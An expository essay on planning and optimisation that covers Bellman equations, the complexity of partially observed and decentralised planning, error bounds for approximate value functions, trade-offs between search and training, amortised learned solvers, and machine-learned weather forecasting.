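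Suppose a machine is either good or worn. A good machine earns £1,000 a week and has a 20% chance of being worn by the following week. A worn machine earns £500 a week and stays worn until it is serviced. Servicing costs £400, takes the whole week and makes the machine good again.

In the 1950s Bellman showed that the value function $V^*$ of the best policy satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

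The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equations for the machine are

$$V^*(\text{good}) = 1000 + 0.9\,[\,0.8\,V^*(\text{good}) + 0.2\,V^*(\text{worn})\,]$$

$$V^*(\text{worn}) = \max\{\,500 + 0.9\,V^*(\text{worn}),\; -400 + 0.9\,V^*(\text{good})\,\}$$

The solution is £7,864 for a good machine and £6,678 for a worn one, and the best policy services a worn machine at once. A manager who looks only at this week's income would keep running the worn machine, and that policy is worth £5,000 in total.

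The manager can solve the equation by working backwards from a final week. With one, two or three weeks left, the manager should run the worn machine, because too little time remains for a service to recover its cost. With four weeks left, servicing is worth £1,827 and running £1,720, so servicing becomes the better choice. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, explains that this procedure converges because each step backwards multiplies the largest remaining error in the values by at most $\gamma$. A problem with 1,000 states and ten actions has $10^{1000}$ policies, but one step takes only about ten million multiplications. At $\gamma = 0.9$, about 130 steps reduce the error by a factor of a million.

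The problem can also be written as a linear programme that finds the smallest values satisfying $V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$ for every state and action. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis listed linear programming among the polynomial-time methods in their 1987 paper *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that with older linear programming algorithms, the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm without that dependence, and it applies to Markov decision processes because they can be written as linear programmes.

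### The curse of dimensionality

All these running times are polynomial in the number of *states*, which can be enormous. Each machine may be good or worn, so a factory with 60 of these machines and one service crew has $2^{60}$ states, about $10^{18}$. A table with one eight-byte value per state would fill about nine million terabytes, and each additional machine doubles it. Bellman called this exponential growth in the number of variables the "curse of dimensionality". The same growth limits the exact travelling salesman algorithm that he, Held and Karp found, whose states are the sets of cities already visited.

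This factory can be described briefly as 60 copies of one machine and a rule about the crew. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, some problems have very compact descriptions but provably no algorithm that computes the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. Unlike intractability results based on NP-hardness, this one does not assume P ≠ NP.

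A large number of states does not always make a problem hard. If every machine had its own crew, the factory's problem would split into 60 separate problems with two states each. The shared crew links them, because servicing one machine delays servicing the others.

### Hidden states and several decision-makers

Often the manager cannot see whether a machine is worn and has to judge from the parts it produces. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the planner knows only the history of actions and observations. Bayes' rule condenses that history into a belief, which is a probability for each state. In an example from Garrido-Merchán's monograph, a sensor reports which of two rooms contains an object and is right 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one report of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 85%, and a second raises it to

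$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 97\%$$

The planner needs nothing from the history except its current belief, so the Bellman equation still holds with beliefs in place of states. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number the planner might reach grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, ten steps can produce $4^{10}$ histories, about a million.

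Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite-horizon version of partially observed planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. PSPACE contains all of NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for partially observed planning would also prove P = NP. The extra difficulty arises because choice and chance alternate, so a good plan needs a good action after every possible observation, then another after every observation that might follow. Missing information therefore makes the calculation larger as well as the outcome less certain.

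Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited calculation in advance, a controller with polynomial time and memory for each decision most likely could not carry out the best policy. Near-optimal policies can also be hard to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best unless some complexity classes are equal.

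Over an infinite horizon the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm, however slow, can answer every instance correctly. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for the question of whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Discounting makes approximate answers possible, because distant rewards hardly count. If rewards are at most £1 a step and $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after the hundredth step is worth less than a tenth of a penny in total, so a planner can ignore it.

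The problem is harder still when several agents share a goal but observe different things, like two robots that push a box together and cannot communicate. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that finding the agents' best joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Since P ≠ NEXP is a theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of decentralised planning.

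Their proof starts from a tiling puzzle, which asks whether given types of tile can cover a huge square board so that all neighbouring tiles match. Suppose the board has $2^{20}$ squares on each side, about $10^{12}$ in all. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each robot, bit by bit, in 80 steps. It records only how the squares are related, for example whether they are the same or adjacent. Each robot then names a tile for its own square. The robots lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to one correct tiling, and otherwise score zero.

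Neither robot knows the other's square, so a robot's policy amounts to a choice of tile for every square on the board. The robots can be sure of scoring zero only if both policies give the same correct tiling. A control problem with 80 steps and a modest number of states is therefore as hard as a puzzle with a trillion squares.

Special cases of decentralised problems can be much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes whose complexity ranges from NEXP-complete down to polynomial time. In every class they studied, allowing the agents to communicate left the worst-case complexity unchanged. However, if a free channel makes every observation public, the agents can plan as a single agent, and the problem returns to PSPACE.

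### Estimating what lies beyond the search

When a problem has too many states to list in a table, a program can still search forward from the current state. In chess, a player typically has about 35 legal moves, so there are $35^6$, or about 1.8 billion, ways to play the next six half-moves (three by each side). There are more than $10^{123}$ ways to play a game of 80 half-moves.

Chess programs therefore stop at some depth and estimate the value of each position they have reached. They pass these estimates back up the tree, taking the highest value where it is their turn and the lowest where it is the opponent's. In a problem with one decision-maker, the corresponding plan over $H$ steps maximises

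$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\hat V$ is an estimate of $V^*$. The last term replaces everything beyond the frontier. If $\hat V$ were exact, a chess program would need to look only one half-move ahead and compare 35 numbers.

Some of the saving requires no learning. Once a program has found a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. This technique, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result, and if the program examines the best moves first, it reduces the 1.8 billion lines to about 86,000. A learned model can rank the moves so that the program examines the most promising ones first. The program can also use the ranking to discard moves altogether, which is riskier. Keeping five moves out of 35 leaves $5^6$, or 15,625, lines, but the program will then miss any good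 move that the model ranked sixth or lower.

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind presented in 2017, uses a less rigid method. Its neural network takes a position and returns an estimate of the result and a probability $p(a)$ for each legal move $a$. The search repeatedly walks down the tree, at each position following the move with the largest

$$Q(a) + c\, p(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

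Here $Q(a)$ is the average estimate so far for positions beyond move $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, $N$ is the total for all moves in the position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and shrinks as the search tries them, so the choice depends increasingly on $Q(a)$. During training, the program made 1,600 such walks before each move, then chose a move with probability proportional to the number of times it had tried it.

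### How training produces the estimate

One could train a value function on completed games by labelling each position with the final result. Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. After each step it compares the estimate for the old state with the reward received plus the estimate for the new state, and it corrects the old estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference:

$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \hat V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\,\big]$$

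Suppose the current estimates for the factory's machine are £7,000 when good and £6,000 when worn. The good machine runs for a week, earns £1,000 and becomes worn. This outcome implies a value of 1,000 + 0.9 × 6,000 = £6,400, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate for a good machine falls from £7,000 to £6,940. Over many weeks, these corrections average out the effects of chance.

The method needs only observed or simulated steps, not a table of transition probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that exact dynamic programming updates every state in each sweep, while reinforcement learning updates only the states it visits. A neural network also applies what it learns from one state to similar ones, so it can estimate values for states that never occurred in training.

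Gerald Tesauro showed in the early 1990s how well this could work with a backgammon program that learned from games against itself. After about 1.5 million games, it played close to the level of the best humans. Backgammon has roughly $10^{20}$ positions, far too many to list in a table. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, 2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games that combine chance with full information, but the running time is polynomial in the number of positions, which limits the algorithm's practical use for games this large.

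AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, using search to choose its moves, and its network learns to predict those moves and the winner of each game. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the improved network then makes later searches stronger.

These methods give up guarantees in return. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that it has. In the survey's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally did as well or better wherever it was feasible.

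### What an error in the estimate costs

Suppose that $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ in every state, and that the planner always takes the action that looks best one step ahead. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that the expected total reward then falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

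The planner prefers a worse action only if $\hat V$ is too high for the states that follow it or too low for those that follow the best action. Each error is at most $\varepsilon$ and is discounted by $\gamma$ because it lies one step ahead, so the choice loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The planner may make a similar mistake at every later step, so the total discounted loss is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, which equals the bound.

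A small example comes close to this worst case. A company pays £19 a month to store a machine it no longer needs and could scrap for nothing. It should scrap the machine at once, so the true value of both states is zero. A model estimates the value of the stored machine at +£10 and the scrapped one at −£10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the machine appears to be worth −19 + 0.99 × 10 = −£9.10, and scrapping it 0.99 × (−10) = −£9.90. The company therefore keeps the machine, and it repeats this choice every month because the comparison never changes. The total discounted cost is £1,900, just under the bound of £1,980, although neither estimate was wrong by more than £10.

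The bound grows with the horizon because the planner can repeat the mistake more often. About $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps carry significant weight, so ten steps matter for $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundred for $\gamma = 0.99$. For an error of £10, the bound is £180 at $\gamma = 0.9$, £1,980 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and £19,980 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

Keeping $\varepsilon$ small is also harder over a long horizon, because the values get larger. If rewards are never negative and every estimate is within 1% of the largest possible value, the planner loses at most 18% of that value when $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 198%, which is more than the planner could possibly lose.

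Searching further before applying the estimate reduces the effect of its errors. If the program calculates $H$ steps exactly, the bound falls to $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the storage example, a two-month search gives −£9.80 for scrapping the machine now and −£28.01 for the best plan that keeps it, so the company correctly scraps it. Two steps are enough to correct this decision, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ they lower the bound only from £1,980 to £1,960, and halving it takes a 70-step search.

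Exact search also requires an exact model of what each action does. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses the case where the model is only approximate. A deeper search then relies less on the value function but more on the imperfect model, so searching as deeply as computation allows is not always best.

In practice nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because measuring it requires $V^*$. Singh and Yee replace it with the largest gap between $\hat V$ and the value calculated from it one step ahead, divided by $1-\gamma$. In the storage example this gives an upper limit of £1,910 on an error that is actually £10. Actual losses can also be far below the bound, because only differences between estimates affect the choice. A model that overestimates every state by the same £1,000 still leads to optimal decisions. Errors cause losses when they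 favour some actions over others, and a planner who always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick overestimated ones.

Singh and Yee add that a policy that loses little discounted reward may still be far from succeeding at the task. If the only aim is to reach a goal, the difference in value between reaching it and wandering forever can be tiny, and a small error can hide it.

### Exchanging training for search

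AlphaGo Zero's network can play with or without search, so the two can be compared directly. DeepMind rated both versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning odds of ten to one. Playing the network's preferred move without search earned a rating of 3,055, and adding search raised it to 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Even the lower rating depends heavily on search, because search produced the network's training data.

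In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much computing in training can replace computing in search. He trained many programs of a similar design to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. At equal playing strength, a program trained with ten times as much computing needed only about a fifteenth as much for search, until the search was down to a single evaluation. Whether this saves computing overall depends on how many games the program will play.

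In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play chess without search. It had 270 million parameters and learned from about 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because it could estimate a winning chance above 99% for several moves and might keep switching between them. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. Singh and Yee had described this difficulty, in which differences that matter for reaching the goal are too small for the estimates to show.

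Language models allow a similar trade-off. They can use more computing on a question by writing out a longer chain of intermediate steps, or by producing many answers from which a checker selects one. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared this with training a larger model, using mathematics problems and equal total computing. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra computing at answering time could let it outperform a model 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, using the extra computing for training worked better, because the small model rarely produced a correct answer for the checker to find.

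Longer reasoning also brought diminishing returns. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, which made it continue. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 50% to 57% and then levelled off.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested what reinforcement learning adds to a language model's reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. When the models had many attempts and a problem counted as solved if any answer was right, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Training had mostly made the models more likely to give, on the first attempt, answers that the base models could already find through repeated sampling. The trained models therefore need fewer attempts, which is especially useful where nobody can check hundreds of answers, but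 training does not extend the range of problems they can solve.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, their model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The length and variety of training may therefore affect how far it takes a model beyond the answers that search could already find.

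Extra reasoning can even make answers worse. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) gave models simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, and accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer. Each step of written reasoning can introduce a mistake that later steps build on, whereas a chess program's search follows exact rules.

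## How training replaces calculation for each case

Amortisation means doing a large amount of computation once, in training, so that each later instance needs little. AlphaGo Zero's network took a great deal of computing to train, but it evaluates a new position in a fraction of a second. The same approach can be used for routing and packing problems. A haulier plans new routes every morning, and a classical solver starts from scratch each time, even though the map changes little from one day to the next.

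### From sample instances to a trained model

Training starts with instances like those the model will later be used on. The haulier can take them from past orders or write a program that places customers at random on a map. The program can generate as many instances as needed, but they will be unrepresentative if the real customers cluster in towns.

The model also needs a training signal, which can come from solved examples. A classical solver finds a good tour of each map, and training adjusts the model to choose the same next city at every step. Suppose the solver's tour goes from York to Leeds and the model gives Leeds a probability of 25%. The loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, is then −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 50%, it would be about 0.69.

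This is imitation learning, which requires example solutions to be computed first. Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tackling GNARLy Problems* that for NP-hard problems this restricts training to small instances or approximate solutions. The loss can also penalise a correct answer, because a tour driven in reverse is just as short but visits a different city next.

Training with a reward for solution quality doesn't require a solver. The model builds tours, a program measures them, and training favours the choices that led to shorter tours than average. If three attempts at one map give tours of 100, 104 and 108 km, the average is 104 km, so the choices in the first attempt become more likely and those in the last less likely. A model trained this way can in principle surpass every known heuristic. But the length of a tour doesn't show which of its 60 choices was bad, and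 Schutz and colleagues found that learning from rewards can give more variable results than imitation.

Once trained, the model can produce a solution to a new instance in a single pass or add a short search. A typical search for a problem with 50 customers builds one solution starting from each customer, repeats this on eight rotated or mirrored copies of the map, and keeps the best of the 400 results.

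### What the model predicts

A model need not produce the whole answer, and what it does produce determines whether any guarantee of quality survives.

The most direct approach is to predict a complete solution. In *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions*, Kang (2026) did this for auctions in which people bid for bundles of items. Finding the most valuable set of bids that the seller can meet together is NP-hard. Kang's network gives each bid a probability of belonging to that set. Accepting every likely bid might sell the same item twice, so a greedy repair step turns the probabilities into a valid allocation.

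The repair makes the allocation valid, but the method does not limit how much value is lost. The seller can still get a guarantee by calculating an upper bound with fractions allowed, as for the council's repairs, or by also running an approximation algorithm and keeping the better answer.

Building a solution one step at a time makes it easier to keep the solution valid. Schutz and colleagues treat this construction as a Markov decision process, in which the state is the partial solution and the model may choose only among permitted additions. A tour built this way can't visit a city twice. When a model instead labels every part of a solution separately, one wrong label can make the whole solution invalid. If each of 100 labels is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 100 are right only 37% of the time. Step-by-step construction still doesn't guarantee an optimal solution,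 because an early bad choice stays in the tour.

A model can also make choices inside an exact solver. Branch-and-bound does not specify which variable to branch on next, and that choice can greatly change the size of the search. Strong branching tests each candidate by solving the linear programmes on both sides of the split, so 500 candidates require 1,000 linear programmes for a single branching decision. Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a network to imitate strong branching's choices with a fraction of the computation.

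Here the solver still guarantees an optimal solution, because it uses calculated bounds to decide which branches to discard. A bad prediction makes the solver slower, possibly much slower, but does not make its final answer wrong. The guarantee would be lost if the solver used the model's predictions to discard branches.

A model can also predict which algorithm to run. SATzilla, an early system of this kind, predicts how long each of several satisfiability solvers would take on a formula. If all the candidates are exact, the answer is exact whichever one the model picks, and a wrong prediction only makes the run slower. If some are heuristics, the system guarantees only what its weakest candidate does.

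In Kang's auctions, the simplest heuristic accepts the highest bids first. If one bidder offers 100 for everything and three others offer 40 each for separate parts, it accepts the bid of 100, even though the other three total 120. On instances like this, the heuristic lost 16% of the possible value, while the network, trained on such instances, lost almost nothing. On ordinary instances, the heuristic lost 1% and the network 19%. Choosing between them for each instance cut the average loss to 0.5% on an even mixture of the two kinds.

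However, the mixture made that choice easy, because Kang generated all the traps the same way and a single statistic, how unevenly the bids were spread over the items, was enough to recognise them. Real auctions may be harder to tell apart.

Finally, a language model can write the heuristic as program code. In *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the language model generates an idea and a short Python function that implements it. A program scores each function on every training instance. It then prompts the language model either to refine one good function or to write a new one, given two that succeed on different instances. After each round, the program keeps a set of functions that complement one another. Solving a new instance after the search doesn't require the language model.

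Liu and colleagues tested this on bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. They trained on 128 instances with up to 2,000 items. On instances with 10,000 items and bins of capacity 200, the resulting set of functions used 0.14% more bins than a lower bound on the minimum. The classic "best fit" rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room, exceeded the bound by 1.54%. On instances with 1,000 items and larger bins, the two did equally well. These scores use the best function in the set for each instance, which a user packing items as they arrive could identify only afterwards.

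Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee about how the set is selected. With ten functions, the selected set improves on the best single function by at least 59% as much as the best possible set from the same pool would, measured on the training instances. The guarantee doesn't limit how many extra bins a function uses on a new instance. Mathematicians have proved such a limit for best fit, which never uses more than 1.7 times the minimum number of bins. Generated code is short enough to read, so someone could try to prove a similar limit for it.

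### When training pays for itself

Let $T$ be the cost of training, $c$ the cost of solving one instance with the classical method, and $m$ the cost with the model. Training has paid for itself after

$$N^* = \frac{T}{c - m}$$

instances. Suppose training takes 360,000 seconds (100 hours), the classical method 10 seconds per instance and the model 0.1. Each instance then saves 9.9 seconds, and the break-even point is 360,000/9.9, or about 36,400 instances. A company with 100 instances a day would get there in just under a year.

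Making the model faster barely changes the break-even point, which is still about 36,000 instances at 0.01 seconds per instance. The speed of the classical method matters far more. If it needs only one second per instance, the company breaks even after 400,000 instances, or 11 years, and if it needs 0.1 seconds or less, training never saves time. A company that has to retrain after every 20,000 instances also loses time, because it uses 18 seconds of training per instance to save 9.9.

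The formula assumes acceptable solutions from both methods and a fair measurement of $c$. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (Afifi, 2026) builds both conditions into its threshold, the number of instances after which the energy saved exceeds the energy used in training. The threshold exists only if both solvers meet the same quality requirement. In the main experiments, routes had to be less than 5% longer than the best known ones, both on average and at the 95th percentile, with a margin for statistical error. Afifi also measured how the network's energy per instance varies with the number of instances it processes together.

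The test problem was vehicle routing with 50 or 100 customers, where each vehicle can carry only a limited load. The networks were trained using rewards on 4 million random instances. Their performance was compared with that of hybrid genetic search, a strong classical heuristic that combines parts of good solutions and improves the result by local search. This heuristic ran either for 10 seconds per instance or for a small fixed number of iterations. The table gives the results for one of the two network designs on an ordinary workstation, with 64 instances processed together. "Half precision" means that the network calculates with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

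| Customers and network | Network (joules per instance) | Classical search (joules per instance) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.60 | 40.69 (10 seconds) | about 135,000 instances |
| 50 | 6.60 | 0.184 (10 iterations) | never |
| 100 | 45.52 | 40.74 (10 seconds) | never |
| 100, half precision | 14.09 | 40.74 (10 seconds) | about 1.05 million instances |
| 100, half precision | 14.09 | 1.025 (30 iterations) | never |

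The short searches found routes about as good as the network's. With 50 customers, their routes were on average 1.96% longer than the best known ones, compared with 1.78% for the network. With 100 customers, they were slightly better than the network's. The ten-second search had spent nearly all its time on improvements that were not needed to meet the 5% requirement. None of the networks that met this requirement could save enough computation over the short search to make up for its training, on this machine or on a more powerful one.

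When the requirement was relaxed to 10%, a faster way of using one network saved only 0.29 joules per instance compared with the short search on problems with 100 customers. At that rate, it would take about 103 million instances to save as much energy as the training used. The threshold can also be high outside routing. Afifi cites an earlier estimate that a learned model for choosing investment portfolios would offset its training emissions after 4.2 billion uses.

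Counting only the energy used in computing also leaves out the fuel a company burns driving the routes. The saving of 34 joules in the table's first row is the energy in about a millionth of a litre of diesel. The ten-second search found routes as short as the best known, so a van following the network's longer ones would waste far more energy than the computer saved. Afifi accepts that treating all routes within the tolerance as equal suits simulations and planning exercises better than real deliveries. Speed may be a better reason to choose the network over the ten-second search, though not over the short search, which took only 0.002 seconds per instance. The network took 0.03 seconds per instance, and the ten-second search took 0.63 running on 16 processes. Training took 5.4 hours, so the network would save computing time overall only after about 33,000 instances.

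### Weather forecasting

In weather forecasting, unlike routing, the full calculation is feasible. Forecasting centres divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the equations of motion to calculate how its state changes over time. A ten-day forecast at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) takes about 30 minutes on 128 supercomputer nodes, according to *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026).

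The atmosphere amplifies small errors, as the doubling rule did, so ECMWF runs about 50 simulations from slightly different starting states. The spread of this ensemble shows how uncertain the forecast is.

A learned model replaces the equations with a network that maps the state of the atmosphere to its state 6 or 12 hours later. The network learns this mapping from solved examples in decades of archived weather. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 steps of 12 hours.

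The training signal needs care. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability. A model that minimises squared error does best by forecasting half a storm in both, which will certainly be wrong. Newer models therefore produce ensembles and train on the continuous ranked probability score. For members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and an observed value $y$, the version in Cheon (2026), *Sonny-ENS*, is

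$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} |x_m - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m,m'} |x_m - x_{m'}|$$

Lower scores are better. If the temperature is 20°C, two members that both forecast 23°C score 3. Members at 22°C and 24°C have the same average but score 2, because the second term lowers the score when the forecasts show some uncertainty by differing from each other.

#### Cost

Learned weather models differ widely in how much computing their training takes. FourCastNet 3, a model from Nvidia, took about 90,000 GPU-hours by the figures in the Norwegian evaluation. ECMWF's learned ensemble took about a week on 128 GPUs according to *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), or about 21,500 GPU-hours. Cheon trained a smaller ensemble in 65 GPU-hours. It produces 51 forecasts of 15 days in 69 seconds on one GPU. The extra computing does improve accuracy somewhat. A Google model trained with more than 100 times as much computing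 as Cheon's had an average error 6.3% lower.

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that, in operation, ECMWF's learned ensemble is about ten times faster than the physical one and uses about a thousandth of the energy. A learned model at the American weather agency NOAA needs 0.3% of the computing resources of its physical counterpart, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). NOAA's Daryl Kleist cautions, according to TechSpot, that the energy savings don't include the energy used for training.

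Training a weather model, though, takes little computation compared with running physical forecasts. An ensemble forecast of 51 physical simulations, at 64 node-hours each, takes about 3,300 node-hours. If a GPU-hour costs about as much as a node-hour, ECMWF's 21,500 GPU-hours of training equal about seven ensemble forecasts, and the centre makes four a day. The routing networks needed many thousands of instances to make up for their training because each instance saved so little.

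This saving exists only if the centre switches off the physical ensemble, which ECMWF has not done. ECMWF (2026) says in its spring newsletter that it wants to combine the two kinds of model rather than replace the physical one.

#### Accuracy

Learned weather models now have better average scores than physical models. Cheon's ensemble had a lower error than ECMWF's physical ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and forecast time in 2022, and its average error over the first ten days was 8.3% lower.

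Part of that lead comes from a better starting point. Cheon's forecasts began from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather whose state for midnight uses observations made up to nine hours later. Forecasters don't have those observations when they start a real forecast. Starting from the analysis available at the time raised the first day's error by 9 to 14%, though the effect nearly disappeared after ten days.

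Google's WeatherNext 3 has passed a stricter test, because it runs in real time. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with the latest version of ECMWF's learned ensemble over six weeks in July and August 2026. WeatherNext 3 had about 10% less error for conditions above the surface in the first week of the forecast. In tests on 2024 data, it cut the short-range error for temperature at weather stations by up to 40% relative to ECMWF's physical ensemble. Learned models have a smaller lead at longer range, and *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that ECMWF's learned model was only narrowly ahead of its physical one in weeks three and four.

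For wind speed, however, Kocsis and Baran found that ECMWF's physical ensemble gave substantially better forecasts than its learned ensemble at every range. They compared the two at more than 9,000 weather stations from July to November 2025. Resolution is a likely reason, since wind depends on local terrain and the learned model's grid points were about 31 km apart, compared with about 9 km for the physical model. Most of the difference disappeared when Kocsis and Baran used past observations to correct both forecasts statistically. WeatherNext 3, a learned model with a finer grid, forecast wind at stations about 5% better than ECMWF's physical ensemble at short range, so learned models are not inherently worse at forecasting wind.

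Results are more mixed for extreme weather. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, found that learned models mostly did better on extreme temperatures and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Physical models tended to be better at estimating an event's intensity, and they kept their advantage for record-breaking events, which by definition lie outside the training data.

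The more useful forecast can depend on the decision. One study in the review compared the economic value of ECMWF's physical and learned forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. The physical model predicted more of the extremes, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap relative to the damage. The learned model gave fewer false alarms, so it was more valuable where protection is expensive. Combining the two may help in both situations. NOAA runs an ensemble that mixes learned and physical forecasts, and insideHPC reports that in initial tests it consistently beat ensembles of either kind alone.

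#### What the learned models still take from the simulations

Stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave gaps in their coverage of the atmosphere, which ECMWF fills by combining their observations with a short forecast from its physical model. The result, called an analysis, is the starting state for the next forecast. ERA5 applies the same procedure to past decades. Most learned models therefore depend on physical simulation for both their training examples and the starting state of every forecast. ECMWF states that it used no observations directly to train the current version of its learned ensemble.

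This dependence caused a problem in 2026, when ECMWF prepared an upgrade of its physical model and the existing learned ensemble performed worse from the new model's starting states. ECMWF therefore had to introduce a retrained version on the same day as the upgrade, 12 May. The final stage of training, which included data from the new physical model, took 7,900 steps, after 300,000 steps on ERA5. Adapting a model to such a change can thus take much less computation than training it from scratch, which makes frequent retraining more practical than one would estimate from the break-even formula.

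Learned models also inherit errors in the analyses, which have known biases in rainfall and surface temperature. WeatherNext 3 reduces this problem by adding raw satellite images to its input and station measurements to its training targets. It can also update its forecasts more often, because new satellite images arrive every hour and new analyses only every six hours. It still needs ECMWF's analyses for training and starting states.

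ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026) describes a prototype weather model that learns only from observations and builds its own starting state from the latest 30 hours of them. It now runs daily in real time and can deliver a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving. So far it uses only part of the available observations, and it has to handle gaps, delays and faulty readings that the physical model's analysis would otherwise have handled.

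## How learned solvers compare with classical algorithms

A learned weather model competes with a simulation that takes a supercomputer half an hour. Learned solvers for routing, graph and satisfiability problems face harder competition, because many classical heuristics for these problems run in seconds or less and researchers have been improving them for decades. Test results therefore depend heavily on which classical method is used for comparison. They also depend on instance size, hardware, the time limit and how closely the test instances resemble the training ones.

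### The dispute over independent sets and Max-Cut

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, applied one method to Max-Cut and to independent sets, which are groups of points with no links between them. They used a graph neural network, which keeps a list of numbers for every point and repeatedly updates it from the lists of neighbouring points. For independent sets, the network finally gives each point $i$ a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises a loss of the form

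$$-\sum_i x_i \;+\; 2\sum_{\text{links } ij} x_i x_j$$

The first term contributes −1 for each chosen point, and the second adds a penalty of 2 for each link with both ends chosen. In a chain of three points, choosing the two outer ones gives −2, while choosing all three gives −3 + 4 = 1. Rounding each point's number to 0 or 1 then produces the set. Schuetz and colleagues reported that the network matched or outperformed existing solvers and could handle problems with millions of variables.

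Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi disputed this in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2022). Their greedy algorithm picks a point with the fewest links, removes it and its neighbours, and repeats until no points are left. On sparse random graphs it found larger independent sets than the network, and with a million points it was about 10,000 times faster. Stefan Boettcher raised a similar objection about Max-Cut, where the network's cuts were barely better than those of gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps, and worse than a greedy algorithm's.

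Schuetz and colleagues replied to both critics in 2023. They argued that the critics had singled out sparse graphs, where greedy algorithms would be expected to do well, and that networks like theirs had beaten greedy algorithms on denser, harder graphs. They also reported better results from an improved version of their network. But sparse random graphs were a main test in the original paper, so the critics had not picked an unfair example. The method also requires training a new network for every graph, so training on one graph does not save work on later ones.

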